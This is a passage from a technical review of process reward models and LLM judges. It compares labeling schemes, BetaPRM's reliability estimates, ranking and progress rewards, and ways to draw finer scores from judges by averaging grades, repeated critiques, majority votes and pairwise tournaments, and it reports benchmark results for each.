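The experiment favoured hard labels in other ways too. The filter checked where the rollouts placed the first error, which confirms hard labels but doesn't reduce the noise in soft ones. The team trained on hard labels with cross-entropy and on soft labels with squared error, so the loss changed along with the labels. They also ranked solutions by the product of their step scores, which works poorly when the scores are success probabilities. For example, a correct solution whose success probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.95 has a product of 0.17, while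 a wrong one with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 has a product of 0.18. None of these tests used the reward models to choose between unfinished solutions.

Hard labels are unbiased when each step gets only one rollout, because the chance of a 1 then equals the step's success probability. A reward model can therefore learn success probabilities from finished solutions alone, if every step is labeled with the outcome of its solution. Each label is very noisy, but the average over similar steps is right.

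*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tested a model trained on outcomes in this way, called an outcome-supervised value model, in beam search. The search kept four partial solutions, and Qwen3-1.7B wrote 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each. The outcome-supervised model was competitive, while a model trained on pseudo-labels (automatically generated labels for individual steps) did much worse. The paper's own method, which combines step and outcome labels, did best overall. With a reward model built on Qwen3-4B and 12 continuations, it beat the outcome-supervised model by 4.9% on both MATH500 and Gaokao, a set of Chinese exam problems. These results are direct evidence about ranking unfinished solutions, but accuracy alone can't show whether the better scores were less saturated or just in a better order.

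Researchers still use both kinds of label, which *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes as the two common choices. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) argues for soft labels with cross-entropy on the grounds that success rates near 0 or 1 are confident estimates and give strong training signals, while rates near 0.5 are uncertain and have less influence. But a rate of 0.5 measured with 1,000 rollouts is a precise estimate of an even chance. A soft label records only the success rate, not how reliable it is.

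### BetaPRM: a score and its reliability

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* introduced BetaPRM in May 2026. For each step, the model separately predicts a score μ, which estimates the probability of success, and a concentration κ, which is high when that estimate should be reliable. As in many other reward models, μ is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". A small additional output layer computes κ.

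Together, μ and κ define a Beta distribution over the unknown success probability, with parameters

$$\alpha=\mu\kappa,\qquad \beta=(1-\mu)\kappa.$$

If K of N rollouts succeed, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to exactly that count:

$$\Pr(K\mid N,\alpha,\beta)=\binom{N}{K}\frac{B(K+\alpha,\;N-K+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where B is the beta function. The standard deviation of the predicted distribution, which serves as the model's uncertainty, is

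$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

Suppose two steps both score 0.7, but one has a concentration of 4 and the other 99:

| | κ = 4 | κ = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty σ | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Predicted chance of 11 successes in 16 | 9% | 19% |
| Predicted chance of 4 successes in 16 | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Score minus half of σ | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The confident prediction has the lower loss if 11 rollouts succeed, but a much higher loss if only four do. The model can't learn κ from a single count. It has to be trained on many steps that it treats as similar, and κ should be low where their success rates vary widely.

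A second loss term penalises high concentration when the score is far from the observed success rate. Removing it lowered average best-of-16 accuracy by 1.0 percentage point in the one model tested.

The paper contrasts this use of counts with standard training, which treats K/N as an exact target. The two are similar, though, because cross-entropy with the soft label K/N equals the negative log-likelihood of the count under an ordinary binomial distribution, divided by N, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the score. N was 16 for every step, so the standard model was in effect already fitting the counts. The main change is the second output, which lets the model represent uncertainty without changing its score.

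The researchers trained both versions on about 3.2 million steps from solutions to questions with images, using four open-weight models as starting points. Both then selected from the same pools of 16 solutions written by InternVL2.5-8B. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks in percent:

| Starting model | Standard reward model | BetaPRM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 36.5 | 37.7 | 1.29 |
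| InternVL3-8B | 35.7 | 37.2 | 1.46 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 33.3 | 36.7 | 3.37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.2 | 37.8 | 2.66 |

These gains don't show that BetaPRM's scores became finer, because its selection rule also used reliability. The standard model's solutions were ranked by their average step score. For BetaPRM, the researchers subtracted a penalty for the share of uncertain steps:

$$S=\bar{\mu}-\lambda u.$$

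Here μ̄ is the average step score, u is the share of steps whose uncertainty σ exceeds a cutoff τ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The researchers chose λ and τ from 15 combinations, while the standard model had no settings to tune. They didn't report a ranking by μ alone, which would have shown whether the scores themselves improved. Qiao and colleagues later measured a gain of only 0.7 points for BetaPRM over their own standard model.

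The uncertainty penalty can separate two solutions with equal scores by favouring the one whose score is more certain. But if both scores are accurate averages, the two solutions are equally likely to be correct. Favouring certainty helps when the highest scores tend to be overestimates and the uncertain ones are overestimated most, which is plausible when a search picks the maximum of 16 noisy scores.

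Saturation also compresses σ. At a score of 0.99 it can't exceed 0.10, however low the concentration, and at 0.999 it can't exceed 0.03.

BetaPRM performed about the same as the standard model on a test of finding wrong steps. Its overall F1 was equal for one starting model, slightly higher for two and slightly lower for one. The test uses a threshold to turn each score into a verdict, so it measures error detection and not how well the model ranks good candidates.

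### Adaptive sampling with BetaPRM

Reliability is more clearly useful for deciding when to stop sampling. The researchers built a procedure called Adaptive Computation Allocation, which works as follows:

1. Write four complete solutions. Give each a value S, the average of μ − 0.5σ over its steps, and an uncertainty U, the average of σ.
2. Stop if the leader's S − 0.3U is higher than every competitor's S + 0.3U.
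3. Otherwise, take the competitor with the highest S + 0.3U and find its first step where μ − σ is below 0.3. If there is no such step, take its most uncertain one.
4. Keep the part before that step and write four new continuations from there.
5. Repeat until the stopping rule applies or there are 16 solutions.

Suppose the leader has S = 0.80 and U = 0.05, so its lower bound is 0.785. If a competitor has S = 0.72 and U = 0.10, its upper bound is 0.75, which is below 0.785, so the procedure stops. If the competitor's U were 0.25, its upper bound would be 0.795 and the procedure would continue.

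With BetaPRM models built on InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this method used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than writing all 16 solutions from scratch. Accuracy rose on all four benchmarks with both models, by an average of about 1.2 points. Without early stopping, average accuracy was lower than with ordinary best-of-16. The researchers suggest that extra candidates can distract an imperfect reward model, the effect Joo and Klabjan describe in beam search.

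The BetaPRM researchers tested whether the learned reliability mattered by running the same procedure with a standard reward model and estimating σ from the score alone, as the square root of μ(1 − μ). BetaPRM was more accurate in all eight comparisons, by about 2 points on average, and used fewer tokens in seven. The scores came from two differently trained models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reliability either.

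### Training on pairs and rankings

Cross-entropy scores each step separately, so nothing in the loss directly requires a better step to outscore a worse one. A pairwise preference does. It consists of two continuations of the same partial solution, one of them marked as better. If their logits are z₁ for the better one and z₂ for the other, the usual loss is

$$L=\log\bigl(1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)}\bigr).$$

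Suppose two steps both have a logit of 5, which gives each a score of 0.993. If both have the hard label 1, the slope of cross-entropy is only 0.007 in size and pushes both logits up. The slope of the pairwise loss is 0.5 in size and pushes the logits apart, so this loss can keep separating the two steps when cross-entropy would barely change their scores.

Pairwise training doesn't ensure calibrated scores, because adding the same amount to both logits doesn't change the loss. If the two continuations in each training pair share a parent, the loss also doesn't determine how continuations of different parents compare, and beam search relies on that comparison. Preferences derived from rollout counts are also as noisy as soft labels.

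Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, instead rank the steps within one solution. They assume that an ideal language model usually follows a correct step with another correct one, and that it reaches the right answer more easily from a correct partial solution than from a wrong one. It follows that its chance of success rises with each correct step. For example, suppose the chance is 0.9 if the third step is correct and 0.1 if it is wrong, and the model gets the third step right 80% of the time. After the second step, its chance is

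$$0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74,$$

which is lower than the 0.9 it reaches after a correct third step. By the same argument, the chance falls with each further wrong step. If a solution has three correct steps followed by three wrong ones, the target ranking is

$$Q_6<Q_5<Q_4\ll Q_0<Q_1<Q_2<Q_3,$$

where Q_t is the value after step t, Q₀ is the value before the first step, and ≪ marks a large gap. The loss trains the reward model to reproduce this order.

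A model that gives every correct step the same score can't follow this ranking exactly, so the ranking discourages that form of saturation. But the ranking grades correct steps only by how far the solution has progressed. It never compares two correct second steps from different solutions, even though beam search has to choose between such steps.

Li and Li evaluated the method with best-of-N, which ranks finished solutions to the same problem, not with tree search. On MATH500 solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, it raised accuracy from 39.8% to 51.4%. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) has since adopted the ranking loss as a training objective, alongside cross-entropy and squared error.

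### Rewards for progress

Ranking partial solutions by their chance of success can favour a poor step that follows a good start. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, propose scoring the change that a step brings:

$$A=\text{success probability after the step}-\text{success probability before it}.$$

In one of their examples, a search compares a step that lowers the probability of success by 0.05 with a step in another partial solution that raises it by 0.20. Suppose the first step takes the probability from 0.60 to 0.55 and the second takes it from 0.20 to 0.40. A search that ranks steps by the resulting probability picks the first. If it ranks them by that probability plus the change, the totals are 0.50 and 0.60, so it picks the second.

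The first is still more likely to lead to a correct answer. The case for the second is that the search should explore a line of reasoning that has just improved, especially when it can keep only a few partial solutions.

Subtracting the parent's success probability from the scores of its continuations does not change their order or separate tied scores. If a parent and all its continuations score 0.99, the continuations are still tied after the subtraction, each with a score of 0.

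Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a second language model, called the prover, which completes the solutions in place of the model that runs the search. A good prover has intermediate strength. A very strong one succeeds from almost anywhere and a very weak one almost always fails, so in both cases a useful step barely changes the prover's success rate, just like a step that merely restates the question.

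One way to build a stronger prover is to give the original model K attempts and count a success if any of them is correct. Its success probability is then 1 − (1 − p)^K, the same formula that governs hard labels. Suppose two continuations have success probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 with a single attempt:

| Attempts K | First continuation | Second continuation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
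| 8 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

With eight attempts, the difference is almost four times as large, so small errors in a trained reward model are less likely to reverse the order. With 64 attempts, the difference nearly disappears. The best number of attempts, K, depends on the problem. If two continuations had single-attempt success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, eight attempts would already put both above 0.99. Setlur and colleagues likewise found that K worked better when it was above 1 but not too large.

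"Rewarding Progress" trained reward models to predict progress and tested them with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Beam search with these scores was over 8% more accurate than selecting among complete solutions with an outcome reward model, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. This comparison changes both the reward model and the search method. The paper also reports a result more relevant to ranking, that search worked better when progress was added to the usual success probabilities than when those probabilities were used alone.

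GenPRM also labels each step by comparing success rates before and after it, but records the result only as 0 or 1. Its training therefore discards the size of the change, which a progress reward is meant to measure.

### Reading all the candidates together

A reward model can also compare candidates while scoring them. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that processes all N candidates at once, so its score for one can depend on all the others. Its input is the language model's internal representation of each final answer. The verifier is little more than a single transformer layer (the standard building block of language models).

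The loss is ordinary cross-entropy on whether each answer is correct, so the comparison between candidates enters only through the input. Kim and colleagues also give the verifier information on which answers are mathematically equivalent and what share of the candidates agree with each one. They average the logits of equivalent answers, so those candidates get the same score. These ties are harmless because equivalent answers are either all correct or all wrong.

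They trained the verifier on 64 solutions to each of 224 problems, written by a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. One control was the same verifier trained and tested on a single candidate at a time. Another was a probe, a small network that predicts correctness from the last token of one answer. The table gives best-of-64 accuracy in percent:

| Selector | MATH | OlympiadBench | AMC12 | AIME | Omni-MATH |
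|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.2 | 48.4 | 44.0 | 35.9 | 27.9 |
| Same verifier, one candidate | 72.5 | 46.3 | 51.6 | 46.2 | 31.8 |
| Probe | 74.3 | 51.1 | 52.7 | 49.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.9 | 52.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 | 33.9 |
| Verifier reading all 64 | 76.1 | 53.7 | 58.7 | 51.0 | 35.4 |

The multi-sequence verifier ranked candidates best on all five benchmarks. The paper's headline gain of up to 6% is relative and corresponds to 3.5 points on AMC12. The verifier had no advantage over the best alternatives with four candidates, and it led on four of the five benchmarks with 16.

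Calibration improved much more than selection. On AIME, the verifier's Brier score was about half the probe's, but its best-of-64 accuracy was only 2 points higher. Disagreement among the 64 answers the verifier sees indicates how hard the problem is. This information can improve calibration on every candidate without helping to choose between them.

Much of the ranking gain may also come from information about which answers agree. When Kim and colleagues trained a version without logit averaging and replaced the equivalence check with coin flips, its accuracy on Omni-MATH fell from 34.8% to 33.6%, about the same as the probe's. But the verifier does more than pick the most common answer, since it beat majority voting by 15 points on AIME.

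A second version scores intermediate answers. Whenever the language model writes "Wait", the program asks it for an answer at that point, and it stops all 64 solutions once any answer scores above a threshold. On MATH, this version used less than half the tokens to match the best accuracy of the verifiers that read one candidate at a time. Kim and colleagues used these scores to decide when to stop and which answer to submit, but not to choose which partial solutions a search should extend.

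## Experiments that draw finer scores from the same judge

A language model can act as a judge without retraining. It is prompted to grade a solution, and a program reads the grade from its output. The same judge can give finer scores if the program also reads the probabilities of the other grades, requests a grade several times, or shows the judge two candidates side by side.

### Averaging over all the grades

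Before a judge writes a grade, it computes a probability for every grade it might write. Programs usually keep the most likely grade and discard the rest. The alternative is to average all the grades, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\bar g=\sum_g g\,P(g).$$

Suppose a judge grades three solutions from 1 to 5:

| Solution | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Most likely grade | Average grade |
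|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.35 |
| B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | 4 | 3.50 |
| C | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 5 | 3.40 |

C ranks first by most likely grade, and the other two candidates tie. Averaging the grades, weighted by their probabilities, ranks A first and C last, because the judge assigns a 35% probability to C getting the lowest grade. Computing the average takes no extra judge calls, but it requires these probabilities, which some companies hide from users.

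Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two readings with four language models as judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench, two collections of paired responses in which one response is known to be better. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges graded each RewardBench response separately from 1 to 9, using the average raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that using the whole distribution usually works better, but the best range of grades varied between judges and datasets.

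GenPRM's score is already an average of this kind, with "Yes" counted as 1 and "No" as 0. Averaging therefore can't prevent saturation when the judge puts almost all the probability on one grade.

A judge's grades tend to be less spread out when it writes an explanation first. Wang and colleagues rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 1 and found that GPT-4o's RewardBench grades had an average standard deviation of 0.039 after a brief explanation and 0.103 without one. When the average grade was used as the score, judges that didn't write explanations were more accurate in 30 of 40 cases. But explanations can also make a verdict much more accurate. On ProcessBench, Zhao and colleagues report an F1 score of 75.2 for GenPRM-7B and 60.0 for a version trained to answer "Yes" or "No" immediately. Removing the explanation might therefore give more graded scores but make the judge less accurate.

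### Do the extra levels carry information?

A finer score leaves fewer ties even if its extra digits are random. To find out whether they mean anything, researchers can look at the pairs that the coarse score ties and count how often the finer score prefers the better candidate. If it does so in a share a of those pairs, and a tie counts as half right, the gain in accuracy is

$$\text{share of pairs tied}\times\left(a-\tfrac12\right).$$

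Wang and colleagues measured both quantities on RewardBench. The last column applies the formula to their results.

| Judge | Coarse score | Pairs tied | Average grade correct on those pairs | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Most likely of 9 grades | 17% | 72% | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o | Average, rounded to one of 9 grades | 16% | 67% | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | Average, rounded to one of 99 grades | 3% | 53% | 0.1 |
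| Llama-3.1-8B | Most likely of 9 grades | 35% | 69% | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Average, rounded to one of 9 grades | 26% | 64% | 3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Average, rounded to one of 99 grades | 7% | 61% | 0.8 |

The gains of 3.7 and 6.7 points account for almost all of the measured improvements of 4.0 and 7.1 points, so the average grade helped mainly by breaking ties. It broke them correctly far more often than chance. With 99 grades, rounding removes almost no useful information for GPT-4o, since the exact average picks the better response in only 53% of the remaining ties.

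These pairs come from chat, safety and reasoning tasks, and one response in each pair is known to be better. Competing continuations of the same partial solution are often more alike than these responses, so the extra score levels may be less informative in a search.

### LLM-as-a-Verifier

*LLM-as-a-Verifier*, a July 2026 paper by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and Nvidia, combines the average grade with repeated calls and separate criteria. Its candidates are mostly complete records of an AI agent's attempt at a task. The judge reads two attempts in one prompt and grades both on a 20-level scale. An attempt's score is

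$$R=\frac{1}{CK}\sum_{c,\,k}\bar g_{c,k},$$

where C is the number of criteria, K is the number of repeated calls for each, and ḡ with subscripts c and k is the attempt's average grade on criterion c in call k.

The researchers varied each number separately, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and 200 attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. They measured how often a successful attempt scored higher than a failed attempt at the same task:

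| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 20 grades | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From 1 to 16 repeated calls | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| From one criterion to three | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

"1 grade" presumably means the program used only the most likely grade, since a scale with one grade would tie every pair. The three criteria were whether the attempt met the task's requirements, whether its output had the right format, and whether its logs were free of errors.

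This measure counts a tie as an error, although a system that picks between two tied attempts at random is right half the time. The difference matters in a test with GPT-5.5, whose interface hides its grade probabilities. The researchers had GPT-5.5 write its reasoning and a grade from 1 to 10, then gave the reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash and used Gemini's grade probabilities. The fourth column below adds half of the ties to GPT-5.5's accuracy (all figures in percent):

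| Calls | GPT-5.5's own grades | Ties | Own grades, ties counted as half | Gemini's average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9 | 10.9 | 80.4 | 80.1 |
| 4 | 77.6 | 7.0 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| 16 | 79.1 | 5.0 | 81.6 | 81.2 |

When ties are broken at random, GPT-5.5's whole-number grades do as well as the finer scores. In this test, then, the extra levels broke ties without adding useful information.

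The same problem probably inflates the gain from more grades. The researchers divided the average score gap between successful and failed attempts by its standard deviation, and this ratio rose only from 0.775 to 0.799 with more grades. If the gaps followed a bell curve, that increase would raise accuracy by 0.7 points, from 78.1% to 78.8%, much less than the measured 4.4 points.

The extra levels did help in one example from the paper, a single pair of attempts that the researchers chose as an illustration. Two agents sped up a database query, but only one properly checked that the results were unchanged. Over 100 evaluations, the most likely grade on a five-level scale was higher for the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times, for 56% accuracy with random tie-breaking. The average over five grades was right 69 times, and the average over 20 grades was right 77 times.

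A test on robot videos is closer to the problem of near-binary scores. An earlier method, TOPReward, scores a robot's progress by the probability that a model assigns to "true", and that score often jumped to 1.0 almost immediately. With the same model, Qwen 3.6, the correlation between the order of the video frames and the order of their scores was 0.565 for TOPReward and 0.966 for the 20-level average, although the 20-level method also averaged five calls. This correlation is also high for any score that rises over time. When Gemini scored coding attempts, the correlation was 0.848 for successful attempts and 0.769 for failed ones.

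For the main experiments, the researchers used 20 grades, eight repeated calls and three criteria, and selected one attempt per task. The table gives the share of tasks solved, in percent:

| Benchmark | Candidates | Average attempt | Selected attempt | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | Five from GPT-5.5 | 83.1 | 86.5 | 92.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software issues) | One each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 | 76.1 | 78.2 | 84.4 |
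| MedAgentBench (medical records) | Five from Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.2 | 73.3 | – |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is about three of 89 tasks. On SWE-Bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 alone solved 76.8%, so selecting among the three models raised the number solved by only about seven of 500 issues.

The largest difference came from 500 pairs of robot videos, where the task was to identify the video with more progress. Choosing by the most likely grade was correct 70.8% of the time, compared with 87.4% for the full method. If ties counted as errors here too, they explain some of the gap.

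### Averaging several critiques

Asking the judge for several written analyses of each candidate and averaging the verdicts can also separate candidates. Suppose a judge would approve step A in 90% of its analyses and step B in 60%. With one analysis of each, A scores higher 36% of the time, B scores higher 6% of the time, and they tie 58% of the time. With eight analyses of each, A scores higher 88% of the time, B scores higher 4%, and they tie 8%.

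Zhao and colleagues tested the averaged version of GenPRM with eight analyses per step. The average F1 score on ProcessBench rose from 57.3 to 63.4 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 75.2 to 80.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 77.6 to 82.6 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The smallest model's score on the GSM8K part fell from 52.8 to 51.3. The test turns each average back into a verdict, so the gains show more accurate verdicts but don't measure ranking. Their best-of-N experiments test the ranking of finished solutions, and GenPRM's lead over other reward models grew with more analyses.

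*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea beyond mathematics. Its model, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, writes its own principles for judging responses to a question, critiques the responses and grades each from 1 to 10. Adding a response's grades from k critiques gives 9k + 1 possible totals, or 73 for eight critiques.

Average accuracy over four collections of response comparisons rose from 67.9% with one randomly sampled critique to 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. But one critique reached 69.9% when the model always chose its most likely next token, so the real gain from 32 critiques was closer to one point. On pairs of solutions to MATH problems, accuracy was 68.8% with one critique generated this way, 68.7% with eight sampled critiques, and 69.4% with 32.

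The team also trained a second model to recognise bad critiques and counted only the better half of the critiques. This raised overall accuracy with 32 critiques to 72.8%, and accuracy on the MATH pairs to 70.0%. A reward model trained from the same base model to output a score directly was still more accurate on the MATH pairs, at 73.2%.

Averaging repeated scores can only help if the scores differ. Another model in the comparison, CLoud, writes a critique but gets its score from a separate output layer. Its critiques varied a lot, but its scores barely changed, and averaging the scores from eight critiques improved accuracy by only 0.3 points.

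Critiques are also expensive. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, estimated the computation for 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem:

| Task | Operations |
|---|---|
| Writing 32 solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| Writing one critique of each | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| Scoring each in one pass, without a critique | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ |

At that rate, writing eight critiques of each solution would take about 12 times as much computation as writing the solutions. The single-pass scorer needed less computation partly because it had only 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion. Combined with a vote over answers, it was more accurate than written critiques at equal computation, up to a total of about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. Above that total, additional solutions helped less and critiques did better.

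### When more votes make selection worse

A majority vote over repeated judgements turns the share of approvals back into a yes or no. With enough calls, a step that the judge approves 90% of the time and one it approves 60% of the time would both get a "Yes" and tie again.

Iyengar derived when such a vote lowers precision. Each solution has its own chance q of being accepted on a single call, because a judge that accepts a wrong solution once tends to accept it again. A majority of k calls (k odd) accepts the solution with probability

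$$B_k(q)=\Pr\bigl(\text{more than } k/2 \text{ of } k \text{ calls accept}\bigr).$$

Let t_k and f_k be the averages of this probability over correct and wrong solutions. They replace the acceptance rates t and f in the earlier formula for precision, which limits accuracy when there are many solutions. A vote of k calls lowers this limit compared with a single call exactly when

$$\frac{f_k}{f_1}>\frac{t_k}{t_1}.$$

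In words, the vote must increase the acceptance of wrong solutions by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones.

Two judges from Iyengar's examples show the difference. Both accept 60% of the wrong solutions on 75% of calls each, and the other 40% on 5% of calls each. Judge A accepts 90% of the correct solutions on every call and the other 10% on none. Judge B accepts each correct solution on 60% of calls. The table below gives the accuracy limits when 40% of solutions are correct and there are many candidates. Its last row, which extends the examples, ranks solutions by their share of approvals.

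| Selection rule | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Majority of many calls | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Highest share of approvals over many calls | 1 | 0 |

Majority voting raises the false acceptance rate from 0.47 to 0.60 for both judges. It adds no correct acceptances for Judge A, but raises their rate from 0.60 to 1 for Judge B. Ranking by the share of approvals works perfectly for Judge A, because only correct solutions get unanimous approval. For Judge B, the share of approvals also separates correct solutions from plausible wrong ones, but it ranks them in the wrong order, because the wrong ones get 75% approval and the correct ones only 60%.

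Iyengar then examined eight real language-model judges on solutions written by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, sending each call to a randomly chosen judge. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had erred independently at their average rate, only about 15% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by that many.

On MATH-500, using nine calls to the judge instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose proportionally more, so the pooled data met the condition for harm. The condition also held for 61% of individual problems, but the average limit barely changed and measured accuracy moved by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers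 by a quarter. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points with four solutions per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

Those gains don't account for the compute used by the judge calls. When a judge call took as much compute as writing a solution, always making nine calls scored 3.8 points below the best allocation on GPQA and 1.7 points below it on MATH-500.

These experiments used majority votes, so they don't show how well the share of approvals would have ranked the answers. Iyengar's combined score selected correct MATH-500 answers 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject judgments. But that score also used reward models, so it doesn't show how well the share of approvals works on its own either.

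### Comparing candidates directly

A judge given two candidates together can look for the step where they differ, even if it would give both the same grade separately. Comparing candidates this way at selection time requires only a different prompt, not a pairwise training loss.

Direct comparison seems to need a capable judge. In the RewardBench experiments by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o was right 90.5% of the time when it chose between two responses and 88.0% when it graded them separately. Both figures use average judgements without explanations. Llama-3.1-8B was right only 68.6% of the time when choosing, compared with 79.3% when grading separately. Judges can also favour whichever response comes first, so the researchers asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

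A judge that must always name a winner has to choose even between equally good candidates. Liu and colleagues warn that majority votes over such forced choices can be biased and can miss small differences in quality. If the judge grades both candidates in the same prompt, it can give similar grades to candidates that are close in quality.

Comparing every pair of N candidates takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, or 190 for 20 candidates. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* reduces this number with a tournament:

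1. Arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare each with its two neighbours. Every candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second, which offsets the judge's preference for one position.
2. Choose the k candidates with the best results as pivots.
3. Compare every other candidate with each pivot, and the pivots with one another.
4. Submit the candidate with the best average result over its comparisons.

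A comparison between candidates with scores R₁ and R₂, each between 0 and 1, gives the first candidate

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

of a win and the second candidate the rest. Scores of 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.60 and 0.40. Even the largest possible difference gives only 0.73 and 0.27, so the size of a lead matters and one narrow win counts for little.

The researchers tested the tournament on Terminal-Bench with 20 attempts per task. V1 in the table is an earlier pairwise method. The numbers of comparisons per task are approximate and were calculated from the reported totals.

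| Method | Comparisons per task | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random attempt | 0 | 52.6 |
| V1 | 100 | 65.9 |
| V1 | 140 | 65.5 |
| Tournament, one pivot | 37 | 65.8 |
| Tournament, three pivots | 68 | 66.2 |
| Tournament, nine pivots | 140 | 67.1 |
| Every pair | 190 | 67.4 |

Comparing every pair solved only 1.6 percentage points more tasks than a tournament with one pivot, a difference of fewer than two of the 89 tasks. Each comparison may also take many judge calls. With three criteria and eight calls per criterion, comparing every pair would take 4,560 calls per task, while the one-pivot tournament would take about 890.

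On AIME math problems, the full method selected correct answers 90.0% of the time, compared with 86.0% for V1, 83.3% for a judge that graded each solution separately and 71.5% for a single attempt. On problems from HMMT, another math competition, it tied with V1 at 73.3%, ahead of separate grading at 63.5%. The methods used different numbers of judge calls and kinds of score, so the gap between separate grading and the others doesn't measure the benefit of pairing alone.

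The researchers also used the method while an agent was working, to choose the best of several possible next actions at each step. This is a greedy search that keeps only one partial attempt. Increasing the number of possible actions from one to nine raised the success rate from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, a test of agents that use tools, and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench.

Comparing every pair of candidates within each step of a beam search, with 16 candidates at each of 20 steps, would take 2,400 comparisons per problem. Paired scoring also poses a problem for MCTS, which averages scores from different parts of the tree. A candidate's score can change with the candidate it is paired with, so scores from different comparisons may not be on the same scale.
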